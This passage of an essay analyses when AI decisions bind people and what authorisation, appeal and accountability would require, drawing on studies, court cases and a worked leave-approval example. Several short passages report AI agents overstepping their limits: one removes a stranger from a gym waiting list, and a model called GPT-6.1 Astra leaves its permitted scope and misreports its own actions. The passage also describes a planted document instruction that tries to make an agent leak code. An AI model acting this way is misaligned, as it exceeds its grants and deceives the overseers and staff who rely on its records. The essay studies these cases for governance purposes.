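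| **Luna's advice to dismiss** | Andon Labs | Yes | The employee stays | Andon Labs |
| **SCHUFA's credit score** | The lender | Depends on the lender's rules | No loan, whatever the score | SCHUFA for the score, the lender for the loan |
| **Uber's fraud flags** | Uber's risk team | Yes, on paper | The driver keeps working, by Uber's description | Uber |
| **Australia's aged-care classification** | Assessors and the department | Assessors may not | The classification stands | The department, on review |
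| **Seymour's orders in Project Vend** | Claudius, another AI agent | No | The order stands | Seymour or the project's staff |
| **Diella's planned role in Albanian tenders** | Procurement officials | Yes, in law | No contract | The responsible official |
| **The AI vote on the Kazakh board** | The fund's managers | No, if the resolution is valid | No resolution, since others must vote too | The board |
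| **An AIC's purchases in Delaware** | Mostly the agent itself | Nobody is there to refuse | The purchase goes through | The agent, if the seller agrees; the member can only stop further ones |

The column on inaction separates the cases best, but it can be misread. If nobody at the bank acts, OQ gets no loan even with a perfect score, so the missing loan doesn't show that a refusal took effect by default. A useful check is whether a different output would change anything if nobody acted on it. If Luna moves a shift from Saturday to Sunday, the assistant's week changes, but if SCHUFA raises OQ's score, nothing happens until someone at the bank uses it.

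The test has to cover everyone between the AI system and the people its decision affects, including those people themselves, because a roster that the system only recommends to a manager can still be binding on her staff.

### A test with four parts

An AI's decision is binding if an enforced rule requires implementers to comply, whether or not they trust the system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) points out that employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting its right to direct them. A survey showing that staff are sceptical of the software is therefore no evidence that they are free to ignore it. But a rule that exists only in a handbook is not enough, as shown by the employee who ignored Luna's rota for months.

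A penalty for refusing to follow an AI's decision can also be enough by itself to make the decision binding. Suppose a bank tells its loan officers that they may depart from the credit score, but cuts their bonus whenever they do. The score binds them despite the written policy. The bank could achieve much the same by blaming officers for bad loans only when they had overridden the score, because cautious officers would then stop overriding it.

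Smaller burdens are harder to classify. An officer who must write two lines of explanation is still free to refuse, but one who needs the consent of two senior managers may not be. Yasseri and colleagues describe an AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one version, a manager decides whether to adopt the recommendation. In another, it becomes the default assignment, and employees must justify overriding it. The software has the same abilities in both versions but more authority in the second. A burden makes a decision binding when it regularly stops people from refusing outputs they believe are wrong. Employees' accounts would help show whether this happens, since abandoned objections leave few records.

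A manager who lacks the time or information to review an AI's roster can still reject it, so that lack alone does not make the AI's decision binding. It matters when her approval turns the roster into an order for someone else, because her review is then only nominal. If her approval binds no one, as when she accepts a suggested reading list, she has only taken advice carelessly.

Organisations can weaken human review by asking for too many approvals. *The Interposition Problem*, a post on an EU discussion forum, argues that people who must authorise every trivial action start approving everything without looking. The post offers no measurements, but its argument is a reason to doubt that adding approvals always adds control. An organisation might get better review by asking for twenty approvals a day instead of two hundred.

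A default that takes effect without approval is binding if the person it affects cannot freely undo it. Robodebt's demands were binding because recipients had to disprove the debt. A meeting that a calendar program adds to someone's diary is not binding, provided the person can delete it without consequences. A right to object before the default takes effect helps only if there is time to use it. A manager who receives a roster at five o'clock for publication at six may have no real chance to stop it.

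A decision binds someone if an enforced rule or a penalty makes them carry it out, or if it takes effect on them without anyone's approval and they cannot freely undo it. A burden that works like a penalty counts as one. Approval does not count if the reviewer could not judge the output.

### Why agreement rates mislead

How often reviewers overturn a system is not much use for telling whether they really decide, unless we also know how often the system is wrong. This applies both to an organisation that cites occasional overturns as evidence that its reviewers decide and to a critic who cites near-constant agreement as evidence that they don't. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and three reviewers each check all of them.

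| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overturned | Correct ones overturned | Agreement with the AI | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless** | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 10% |
| **Careful** | 45 | 0 | 95.5% | 90% |
| **Erratic** | 0 | 45 | 95.5% | 0% |

The careless and careful reviewers differ by only four percentage points in agreement, although one catches nine times as many errors. The erratic reviewer agrees exactly as often as the careful one and catches nothing. In general, if a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, and a reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrong ones and *f* of the correct ones, the agreement rate is

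1 − [*e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*].

When *e* is small, even a large change in *c* barely changes how often the reviewer agrees with the system. Improving the system raises the agreement rate, and so does using a worse reviewer. If the system made only five errors in 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99.5 per cent of the time, the same rate as the careless reviewer in the table.

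An organisation can measure *c* directly by seeding errors. It mixes recommendations it knows are wrong into the normal flow, without telling reviewers which ones, and counts how many they overturn. With 20 seeded errors, the careless reviewer would catch about two and the careful one about 18. If catches are independent, the careless reviewer's chance of catching ten or more is below one in 100,000, so even a short trial is enough to distinguish the two. The organisation has to intercept any seeded errors that reviewers approve before they reach a real person. It should also count how many correct recommendations reviewers overturn, to identify the erratic reviewer.

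The seeded errors need to resemble the system's real ones. Reviewers may notice a $9,000 pay deduction but miss one that is wrong by an hour's pay. Seeding works poorly where nobody can say which answer is correct, as in deciding whether an employee deserves another chance. In such cases an organisation could give reviewers a wrong fact, such as approved leave recorded as an absence, and see whether they find it.

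A low catch rate can mean that reviewers do not notice errors, or that they notice them but feel unable to act, and these problems call for different remedies. Even if Australia's aged-care assessors recognised every wrong classification, they would overturn none. Reviewers should therefore record their own view before they approve or reject the output, in a form that their managers cannot use against them.

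### How readily people defer

Medical researchers have run experiments much like this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in about 46 per cent. They would have made some of these mistakes without any suggestion, but such a large drop is hard to explain unless many were following the suggestions.

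Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who were trained in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the group with unaltered recommendations. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the scores on those cases by about 23 points.

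These doctors faced no rule or penalty, so by the test above the suggestions did not bind them. The results show that an AI can strongly influence people without having power over them. They also suggest that an organisation takes a risk if it relies on a policy of always letting staff reject the AI's output, because people who are free to reject a wrong output often accept it. The figures may not apply to other work, since diagnosing from an image is difficult and a payroll clerk may find it easier to spot a missing day's wages.

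Refusing an AI's recommendations more often would not always lead to better decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised job test. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. These managers were free to refuse the recommendations, but they seem to have used that freedom badly. Whether a decision is binding therefore doesn't depend on whether people would decide better by themselves.

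People may also keep habits they formed while working with a machine after the arrangement changes. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other. Automatic steering made them less likely to give way in return, and this effect persisted after the researchers switched the automation off. Driving is very different from office work, but an organisation that gives reviewers back the right to refuse should check whether they start using it.

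### When the system chooses the options

A person who chooses freely can still choose only among the options she knows about. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), of the bank Santander's AI lab, use "selection power" for an agent's capacity to influence outcomes by shaping which options exist, which ones people see, and how it presents them. They worry that checks on final actions come too late. For example, a system might offer a saver three funds that comply with the bank's rules but leave out a cheaper one that also complies. Every recommendation would pass inspection, but the saver would never know about the cheaper fund, a problem the paper calls "cosmetic alignment".

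Under this test, a shortlist can be binding for the people it excludes while only influencing the person who chooses from it. Suppose a hiring system receives 300 applications and forwards ten to a manager, who interviews whomever she likes. The order and wording of the ten only influence her. But the other 290 applicants are rejected without anyone having to approve it, so the selection is binding for them. It would not be binding if the manager regularly looked through the full list and could easily add people from it. A button that opens the list is not enough on its own. Someone could check whether it is used by placing a few strong candidates among the rejected and seeing whether the manager adds them.

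This part of the definition is easy to overlook because the manager seems to be making the decisions. She may be satisfied with the ten, and if the organisation asked only her whether the system was advisory, her answer would be honest but misleading.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose generating the options outside the agent and keeping "no action" as a possible result, so that the agent cannot force a choice between alternatives it prefers. They tested the design in financial scenarios that included attempts to manipulate the scores, order and framing. It stopped the agent from guaranteeing a particular outcome, though selections still tended to concentrate on some options. The design also moves part of the power to whoever builds the outside generator, who could also leave out the cheaper fund.

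The model's vendor may have limited the options earlier still. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation", because an organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has set. Park gave models 20 business scenarios, each with two possible recommendations, and compared versions of one model before and after alignment, the training vendors use to make a model follow values such as honesty and safety. Alignment made the model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to.

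Some of this firmness is desirable, since few people would want safety advice to weaken under commercial pressure. But it can hide reasonable alternatives. If a model recommends one option 90 per cent of the time and each answer is independent, a manager who asks ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing an alternative at least once. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent. The manager can still reject the advice, so the vendor has influence over her but not power. If she connects the model to a system that acts on its answers, the vendor's choices help determine binding decisions.

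### When nobody has to carry the decision out

A self-executing decision meets the test because it stands unless someone reverses it. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) mentions an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list in Australia because the booking software's interface allowed it. Although the gym had not told anyone to obey the agent, the person lost their place and would have had to notice and complain to get it back.

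Technical access can therefore give a system power that nobody meant to grant. To find binding decisions, an organisation should list what each system can change, including payments, passwords, bookings and access rights, as well as what its policies allow. Checking only the policies would miss the gym's waiting list.

The implementer may also be another program. Fortune reports that in Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Those agents might refuse an instruction, as Claude models sometimes do, so the lead agent's decision is not strictly self-executing. But unpredictable refusals give the affected person little protection. Unless tests with deliberately planted errors show that the other agents reliably stop bad instructions, it is safer to treat the whole chain as one self-executing system.

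A decision can be binding even if it is easy to reverse, though easy reversal can limit the harm. A shop can restore an employee's cancelled door pass in a minute, but the employee may already have missed a shift. Reversal also depends on someone learning of the mistake. If a system wrongly rejects a job application without telling anyone, the applicant and the manager may never know that it made a mistake.

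### Authority without a binding order

Peter Kahl judges an AI system's authority by its position, not by single decisions. On his account, a system acquires authority that governance should address when it meets four conditions together in practice: it has delegated discretion, it persists over time, it is embedded in infrastructure people depend on, and the people it affects cannot exit. Like the definition of power used here, his account does not require the system to have intentions or consciousness.

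The two accounts agree on the aged-care tool, which has discretion over support that older people cannot easily get elsewhere. They disagree about the gym's waiting list. The agent's action was binding for the person it removed, but it was a single intrusion by a system that soon went away, so it lacked persistence and probably delegation. Kahl's conditions are therefore too demanding to identify every decision that needs a remedy.

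Kahl's conditions work better for SCHUFA. A score that a lender may ignore does not bind the lender, but OQ could not avoid being scored if most lenders used the same agency. If ten lenders are each free to disregard the score but nearly all follow it, she may be unable to borrow anywhere, even though no lender had to refuse her. Applying the test to each lender's decision would miss their combined effect. Under Kahl's conditions, that effect counts as authority, which supports the CJEU's choice to give the agency some of a decision-maker's duties.

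"Exit" needs a definition before anyone can apply it. The shop assistant can escape the roster by resigning, but she would lose her income. Almost no employer's software would have authority if every theoretical way out counted as exit, and nearly all of it would if losing anything by leaving ruled out exit. A reasonable test would be whether a person could leave without giving up something they need, such as housing, care or a livelihood. With that test, Kahl's conditions help to show which binding systems matter most and when influence has become strong enough to need its own rules.

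### A line or a scale

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's authority, which covers the decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them. The paper describes decision authority as a continuum and proposes a continuous score for autonomy on each task, based on how the user delegates to, consults and collaborates with the agent. A single ranking would hide the difference between an agent that has authority over a million-dollar budget but asks a human before every purchase and one that may spend only $50 but never asks.

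When the score was tested in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each business orders stock from the next, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped businesses near the start of the chain but harmed those near the end. The score is therefore not a measure of safety.

Whether a decision binds a particular person is better treated as a yes-or-no question. A worker whose roster is set by an AI either has to work on Saturday or doesn't, and she needs to know which before she can decide whether to appeal. Giving the roster an authority score of 0.6 would not help her. The answer is less clear when enforcement is patchy or the burden is moderate, but courts regularly decide yes-or-no questions with unclear boundaries, such as whether someone is an employee. The power of a binding system varies by degree, since its scope, weight and domain can each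 be larger or smaller.

A regulator could use the distinction between binding and non-binding decisions to decide which organisations have duties. Any organisation whose system makes binding decisions would have to declare it, and the people affected would know that they had rights. To stop organisations from using nominal review to avoid the rule, the regulator could presume that a decision is binding whenever it takes effect after a person clicks "approve". The organisation could rebut the presumption with the results of a seeded trial and records of what happened to staff who refused to approve decisions. The organisation holds that evidence, as Uber did in Amsterdam.

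The scale could then determine how demanding the duties are. A tool that assigns lockers might need a seeded trial once a year, and one that cuts people's care might need one every month. In a companion article, Kahl lists minimum conditions for legitimate authority, which include being able to halt a system and trace who is responsible. A regulator could require those of every binding system and reserve costlier measures, such as independent audits, for the most powerful. If it used only a scale, organisations would have a reason to dispute small differences in score, and a system just below a threshold could be exempt even if it could stop someone's pay.

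## What authorisation and accountability would require

A decision can bind people even if nobody had the right to make it, as with Robodebt's demands. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024), a philosopher at the Australian National University, asks what would justify power exercised through AI. The title refers to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know and have, and which options are open to them.

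When software only applies rules that people wrote, Lazar regards it as a tool and attributes the power to those people. But he thinks a system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted differently, and is not under another agent's effective control. His concept of power includes shaping people's beliefs, so he counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as clear cases. On the narrower definition used here, they mostly have influence rather than power.

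Lazar's condition about control fits awkwardly with delegation. A delegator who can watch a system, correct it and withdraw its power seems to have it under effective control, so on Lazar's account the power would still belong to the delegator. On the definition used here, the system has power whether or not the delegator controls it, because the shop assistant has to work on Saturday in both cases. Lazar's condition is still a good test of whether the delegator remains in charge. A regional manager who approves forty rosters in a morning may not have effective control over them, even though she can stop any one of them.

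Lazar thinks power over people needs justifying even when its results are good. On his view, staff could still have grounds for complaint about a system that decides leave requests with fewer mistakes than the managers it replaced. Such power, he argues, can restrict people's freedom, make their relationship with the powerful unequal, and take away a group's control over the terms on which its members live together. He therefore asks what the power is for, how its holder uses it and who holds it.

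Good results can justify only what power is used for, not how it is used or who holds it. Using it in the right way requires consistency, reasons that people can understand, a means of contesting decisions, and review of whoever makes them, with possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. Whoever holds the power must also have the proper authority to use it. Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Google and Apple adopted a design for phone apps that protected privacy but could not support manual tracing. He argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, the choice belonged to the public health authorities of democracies.

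A company's rules may not satisfy Lazar on this point, because they may give an operations director full authority over leave although the staff never had a say. Lazar thinks that the more an institution shapes people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people, which is a reason to agree a leave system's limits with staff or their union. The same process would be excessive for a tool that assigns lockers, and Lazar accepts that not all power has to meet exacting procedural standards.

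His argument also fills a gap in the thesis that binding AI decisions carry the duties of delegation. Delegation explains why a system needs a grant, since it would otherwise be using power nobody gave it, but not why an employee should get reasons or an appeal. An owner can let a deputy buy stock without owing every supplier an explanation. The duty to explain comes from having power over people, especially those who cannot easily leave.

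The conditions therefore fall into two groups. *Authorisation* conditions determine whether a system may make a decision, and they apply to purchases as much as to dismissals. *Accountability* conditions determine what people can find out and put right afterwards, and they matter most when someone has to live with the consequences.

### Authorisation

Nobody can delegate a power they do not hold. Australian law already applies this rule to officials, and Bucci and Lu apply the same idea to software in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. An automated system has only the authority that a person or organisation grants it. Companies can break this rule without noticing, for example when someone with no say over rosters changes the rostering software's setting from "suggest" to "publish". A simple check is whether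 the delegator had the authority to make the same decisions by hand before delegating them.

The delegator should put the grant in writing, with limits and an expiry date. A human deputy who is unsure whether something is part of her job can ask or hold back. Bucci and Lu point out that automated systems do not replicate this judgement, so a vague limit is more likely to lead to unintended actions. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet, who works at the World Economic Forum, describes one possible format, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It is a single record of what an agent may do, in which contexts and under what conditions, and who oversees it. The same agent can have different profiles for different tasks, and the organisation can widen or narrow each one as it learns how the agent behaves. Duet gives no results from organisations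 that have tried it.

A written grant does little good if its limits are too wide. People often give software more access than a task needs because working out the exact limits takes effort. An expiry date helps only if someone reviews the evidence before renewing the grant.

That evidence should show that the system stays within its limits, which is separate from how well it does the task. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not do this reliably enough. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could continue a task without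 asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a job. Jain said it was hard to build a model that pushes through obstacles but keeps to its permitted scope.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the newer model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of scope and one of how it reported its own actions. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a test of one version holds for the next, and a grant of authority should name the version it covers. The press accounts rely largely on what Jain told the Wall Street Journal and give no scores. They do not show how often the model overstepped, or whether it would do so in a narrow job such as approving leave. OpenAI seems to think it can correct the fault, since Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1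 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model and train it to behave better.

A system's record can also improve or get worse after the organisation has granted it power. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models this by mixing the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

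The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. It depends mainly on validated evidence and risk, not on the AI's stated confidence. In simulations, adjusting α over time worked best in most conditions, but when the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved towards the reference did better. Dixon scored all the methods against an objective defined in the paper, so an organisation with other priorities might rank them differently. The formula suits investments because a fund can buy half as many shares. A request for a day off must be either approved or refused, but a company could let a system decide only short requests until the system's record justifies more.

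A system should not pass its power to another system unless the delegator has agreed, because the delegator may know nothing about the new one. Bucci and Lu warn that software can pass on power too fast for people to oversee. If each system grants slightly more access than the next one needs, the last in the chain may have far more than the delegator would have approved. Duet's profile treats a group of cooperating agents as one system. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but someone could replace an agent without the delegator noticing, so changes to the group should also need approval.

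People who must obey a system's orders need to be able to check that they are genuine, as the forged board decision in Project Vend showed. They also need to know what the system is authorised to decide. A shop manager might correctly confirm that a message came from the leave agent, yet be wrong to obey it if it cut someone's pay. Staff will stop checking if it takes much longer than obeying. Checking is easier if valid decisions appear in one place that only the system can write to, and if orders sent by email or chat never count.

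Implementers also need a right to refuse unlawful orders, since a delegator cannot authorise a system to break the law. The right has to be narrow, because decisions would no longer bind if staff could refuse any they considered unwise. A shop manager who thinks a denial of leave is petty should still enforce it and support the employee's appeal, but should refuse to implement a schedule that exceeds the legal limit on working hours. The right is of little use if people lose shifts or bonuses for exercising it. Self-executing decisions have no implementer who could refuse, and the nearest substitute is a separate program that blocks any decision outside fixed legal limits.

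The delegator must be able to take the power back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes ending an agent's mandate, which removes its authority to act for someone, from shutting the agent down. A customer may be able to end the mandate while only the vendor can stop the program. If the vendor is slow, the program may keep sending orders it no longer has authority to give, so the customer needs a way to block them. A system may also be in the middle of a decision when someone revokes its power. Bucci and Lu consider this unavoidable and want organisations to settle in advance whether such decisions stand. Approved leave probably should stand, because the employee may already have booked a flight.

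### Accountability

An employee who is refused leave needs to know why, so that she can decide whether to appeal or ask for other dates. The reasons have to be the ones that produced the decision, as the CJEU held for credit scores. Lazar raises the possibility that very complex systems inherently cannot meet this standard. An organisation can reduce the problem by requiring each refusal to rest on a stated rule and a fact that other software can check, such as the number of people already away that week. If the fact is wrong, the refusal is invalid, whatever happened inside the model. This works less well when the decision needs judgement, such as which of two employees has the stronger claim to Christmas off. If nobody can give a reliable reason for the AI's decisions in such cases, that is an argument for leaving them to a person.

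An appeal must go to someone who can reverse the decision while it still matters. If an employee is refused leave for a wedding, an appeal decided after the wedding is useless. An appeal is also useless if the reviewer sees only the system's output. A second copy of the same model would be a risky reviewer, as Seymour's approval of the onion contract showed. Even a good procedure fails if people are afraid to use it. A casual worker who depends on a manager's goodwill for shifts may give up a day off rather than appeal.

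Records have to show why the system was entitled to decide as well as what it decided. Otherwise an auditor could see that the agent had refused a request, but not whether the grant covered the refusal. GPT-6.1 Astra has given inaccurate accounts of its own actions, which is a reason not to rely on a record the agent writes itself. The software that carries out the decision should keep a separate record. Leave requests can reveal illnesses and family troubles, so the organisation should also limit who can read the records and how long it keeps them.

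Finally, an identified person has to answer for the results. Ferreira traces this duty through the mandate to whoever the agent acts for, or to the agent's owner if no mandate is in force. A company could not then blame its vendor for decisions the agent made on the company's behalf. The person who answers needs the power to narrow or revoke the grant and enough time to study the evidence. A junior administrator who cannot change the system's settings would only be a scapegoat, and a director who answers for sixty systems may know nothing about any of them. Lazar's standard of possible dismissal should apply to the accountable person too, because revoking a bad system's grant does nothing about someone who renewed it despite repeated failures.

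### What software can enforce

Software can check some of these conditions every time an agent acts. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a framework that adds such checks to a company's existing access rules. The framework stores permissions as a network of relationships. For example, it can record that Alice may read a folder, that she has delegated to a planning agent until midnight, and that this agent has delegated to another that reads documents.

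Before an agent can open a file, the software looks for a human who may open it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that human to the agent, and a current session that places the agent in the right part of the organisation. The full set of people and agents with access to a file is

*H* ∪ (*D* ∩ *S*)

where *H* is the set of humans who have permission, *D* is the set of agents with a valid chain from one of those humans, and *S* is the set of agents with a suitable session. Adding agents leaves the humans' permissions unchanged. If Alice's delegation expires, both agents drop out of *D* and lose access, unless another chain supports them. Under stated assumptions, Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent can have access unless a human with the same permission stands at the start of its chain.

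A delegation can cover only some resources, end at a set time, or apply only under certain conditions, such as inside the company's network. It can also require several people's approval or allow at most *K* further handovers, so *K* = 0 forbids sub-delegation. Ibrahim and Li explain how to add the last two options but leave them out of the core model.

Such limits can protect a company even when an agent goes wrong. Suppose an agent that may only read design documents opens one with a hidden instruction to publish the company's code. The instruction might mislead the agent, but the software would block the attempt because the agent has no permission to publish it.

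The checks are also fast. In tests with up to 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, which raised the average in the largest tests to about twice what it was without agents. The data were synthetic, but the results suggest that concern about speed is a poor reason to leave the checks out.

The framework works only if every action passes through a checkpoint. An agent with a company card number could buy things from a website that doesn't use the framework. The software also relies on the relationships it stores being accurate, so someone who can add a false delegation can give an agent real access. It also cannot verify that Alice was entitled to delegate. The company may have allowed her to read a file but not to share it with an AI.

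Organisations also have to turn their policies into rules that software can apply. A limit of ten days is easy to encode, but "reasonable notice" is not, and whoever chooses a number for it is making policy. Bucci and Lu recommend that a system should not act when it cannot confirm its authority. This is sensible for payments, but an employee who gets no decision on a leave request has to work as if the system had refused it, so the system should pass the request to a person.

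Above all, a permitted decision may still be a bad one. The software can confirm that the agent is authorised to decide a request, but not that keeping someone from her sister's wedding was reasonable. Bucci and Lu similarly note that a system can stay within its authorised scope and still produce undesirable outcomes.

### A grant for 4,000 leave requests

Suppose a chain of shops lets an agent decide 4,000 leave requests a month, and 80 of its decisions (2 per cent) are wrong. To keep the example simple, all 80 are refusals of leave that the employee should have had. The chain has one reviewer with 150 hours a month, or 9,000 minutes. If she had to approve every decision, she could give each one

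9,000 ÷ 4,000 = 2.25 minutes.

That may be long enough to notice a wrong date, but not to phone a shop and ask how many people it needs. The chain could instead let the decisions take effect and ask her to examine a random 5 per cent sample (200 cases) and every appeal. With 120 appeals, she would have

9,000 ÷ (200 + 120) ≈ 28 minutes

for each case. The grant might read as follows.

| Condition | Term in the grant | Can software enforce it? |
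|---|---|---|
| **Delegator** | The operations director, whom the board has authorised to decide leave and to delegate those decisions | No |
| **Scope** | Requests from shop staff for up to ten days of annual leave. Sick leave, parental leave and the cancellation of approved leave are excluded | Yes |
| **Expiry** | 30 June | Yes |
| **Fitness** | Version 3.2 only. Any new model or instructions suspend the grant until the system passes its tests again | It can detect a new version, but not judge the tests |
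| **Sub-delegation** | None | Yes, if all access goes through the checks |
| **Genuine orders** | Only decisions in the staff app count, under the agent's own account | Yes |
| **Unlawful orders** | Shop managers must refuse them and tell the reviewer the same day, with no penalty for an honest mistake | Only fixed limits, such as maximum hours |
| **Reasons** | Each refusal gives the rule, the staffing figures and the nearest available dates | It can check the figures |
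| **Appeal** | To the reviewer, who can reverse any refusal and must reply within three working days and before the leave would start | Only the deadlines |
| **Records** | The staff app logs the request, the data used, the version, the grant and the result, and keeps them for two years | Yes |
| **Revocation** | The director or the reviewer can suspend the agent at once, and ten errors in a monthly sample suspend it automatically. Approved leave stands, and shop managers decide open requests | Yes |
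| **Who answers** | The operations director | No |

The sample would find about four of the 80 wrong refusals. If half the people wrongly refused leave appeal, their appeals would reveal another 40, though about two of these would also be in the sample. The reviewer would therefore correct about 42, if she recognised every error she saw. That leaves

80 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 38

people a month who wrongly lose their leave, or 456 a year.

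The number of uncorrected errors depends much more on how many people appeal than on the size of the sample. Doubling the sample would leave 36 errors uncorrected instead of 38, and would cut the time for each case to about 17 minutes. But if only one in ten of the people wronged appealed, about 68 errors would remain. The chain would gain more by making appeals easy and safe than by sampling more cases.

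Having the reviewer approve everything could be better than this arrangement. If she could catch more than 42 of the 80 errors in 2.25 minutes each, more people would get their leave, and they would not have to appeal. The chain could test how many she catches by planting known errors among the requests.

The sample is more useful for measuring the system than for correcting it, since it includes people who never complain. At an error rate of 2 per cent, fewer than 1 in 100 monthly samples would contain ten or more errors, so the automatic suspension would rarely be triggered by mistake. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the suspension would take effect in slightly more than half of months. The chain would probably detect the rise within two or three months, but hundreds of people could wrongly lose leave in the meantime.

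An appeal can also help people who did not make one. Suppose 20 of the 80 errors come from one shop because the system has the wrong minimum staffing level for it. After the first successful appeal, the reviewer could search the records for other refusals based on the same figure and correct all 20. Fewer than 30 errors would then remain. The grant above should be amended to require such a search.

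Appeals are also unlikely to reveal mistakes in an employee's favour. If the agent gives someone leave by mistake, that person probably won't appeal, and the colleagues who have to cover the shift cannot. That leaves only the sample, which would find about one in 20 such errors.

All 38 uncorrected refusals could be fully authorised. The agent would have acted within its scope, on a valid grant, and left a complete record. The operations director would still have to answer for the refusals, and should see the estimate before signing. It would help to know how many mistakes shop managers made when they decided leave requests themselves, but the chain may never have counted them.

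## Rival ways to govern the same decisions

The chain of shops needed a grant with twelve terms before an agent could decide on days off. Critics think there are simpler or better ways to govern such an agent. Some would rely on existing liability law or the law of agency. Others would regulate systems according to the harm they can do, or watch the people who configure them. Critics also object that the delegated-power view neglects persuasion and takes the employer's own power for granted.

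### Liability for a tool

On the tool view, an organisation makes every decision its software produces and is responsible for it under ordinary law. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how simple this can be. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for return flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline then refused the reduction because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

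Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found the airline negligent and awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

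Rivers, the tribunal member, did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada did not tell him. An advantage of the tool view is that a customer does not have to prove that the software had discretion. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But Hedley's mailing-list message, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), describes it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The airline also defended itself badly, since it relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal.

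In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the chatbot gave wrong advice but made no binding decision; the airline itself refused the refund. Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation because the false advice had cost him money. Such a claim requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. If an AI leave agent wrongly refuses an employee a day off, she has not relied on a false statement and may have lost no money. Employment law may help her if the refusal was discriminatory or broke her contract, but it may offer nothing for a simple mistake.

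Liability also makes companies careful only if enough people claim. Moffatt spent about 15 months pursuing C$812. If one in 50 misled passengers did the same, each error would cost the airline about C$16 on average, while each passenger would lose about C$650.

Supporters of the tool view can argue that legislators could add a right of appeal wherever the law leaves a gap, without calling software a delegate. If legislators also required reasons for decisions and a named person to answer for each system, the two views would differ little in practice, mainly over the record of who authorised the system. Air Canada had to pay regardless of who had put its chatbot online, and nobody in the case had to identify that person.

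### What agency law offers

The law of agency is closer to delegation. It applies when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines these rules with economists' work on principals and agents. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website. The instruction does not specify which methods the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

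Lawyers and economists have long studied such questions. Kolt groups them under four headings: what the agent knows that the principal does not, how far its authority extends, whether it is loyal, and when it may delegate. The usual remedies are to reward good conduct, monitor the agent, and punish misconduct. Kolt doubts that these will work well for AI. A reward might not change how a system pursues its goal, the system may act too fast for people to follow, and it is unclear how to impose a fine or social disapproval on software.

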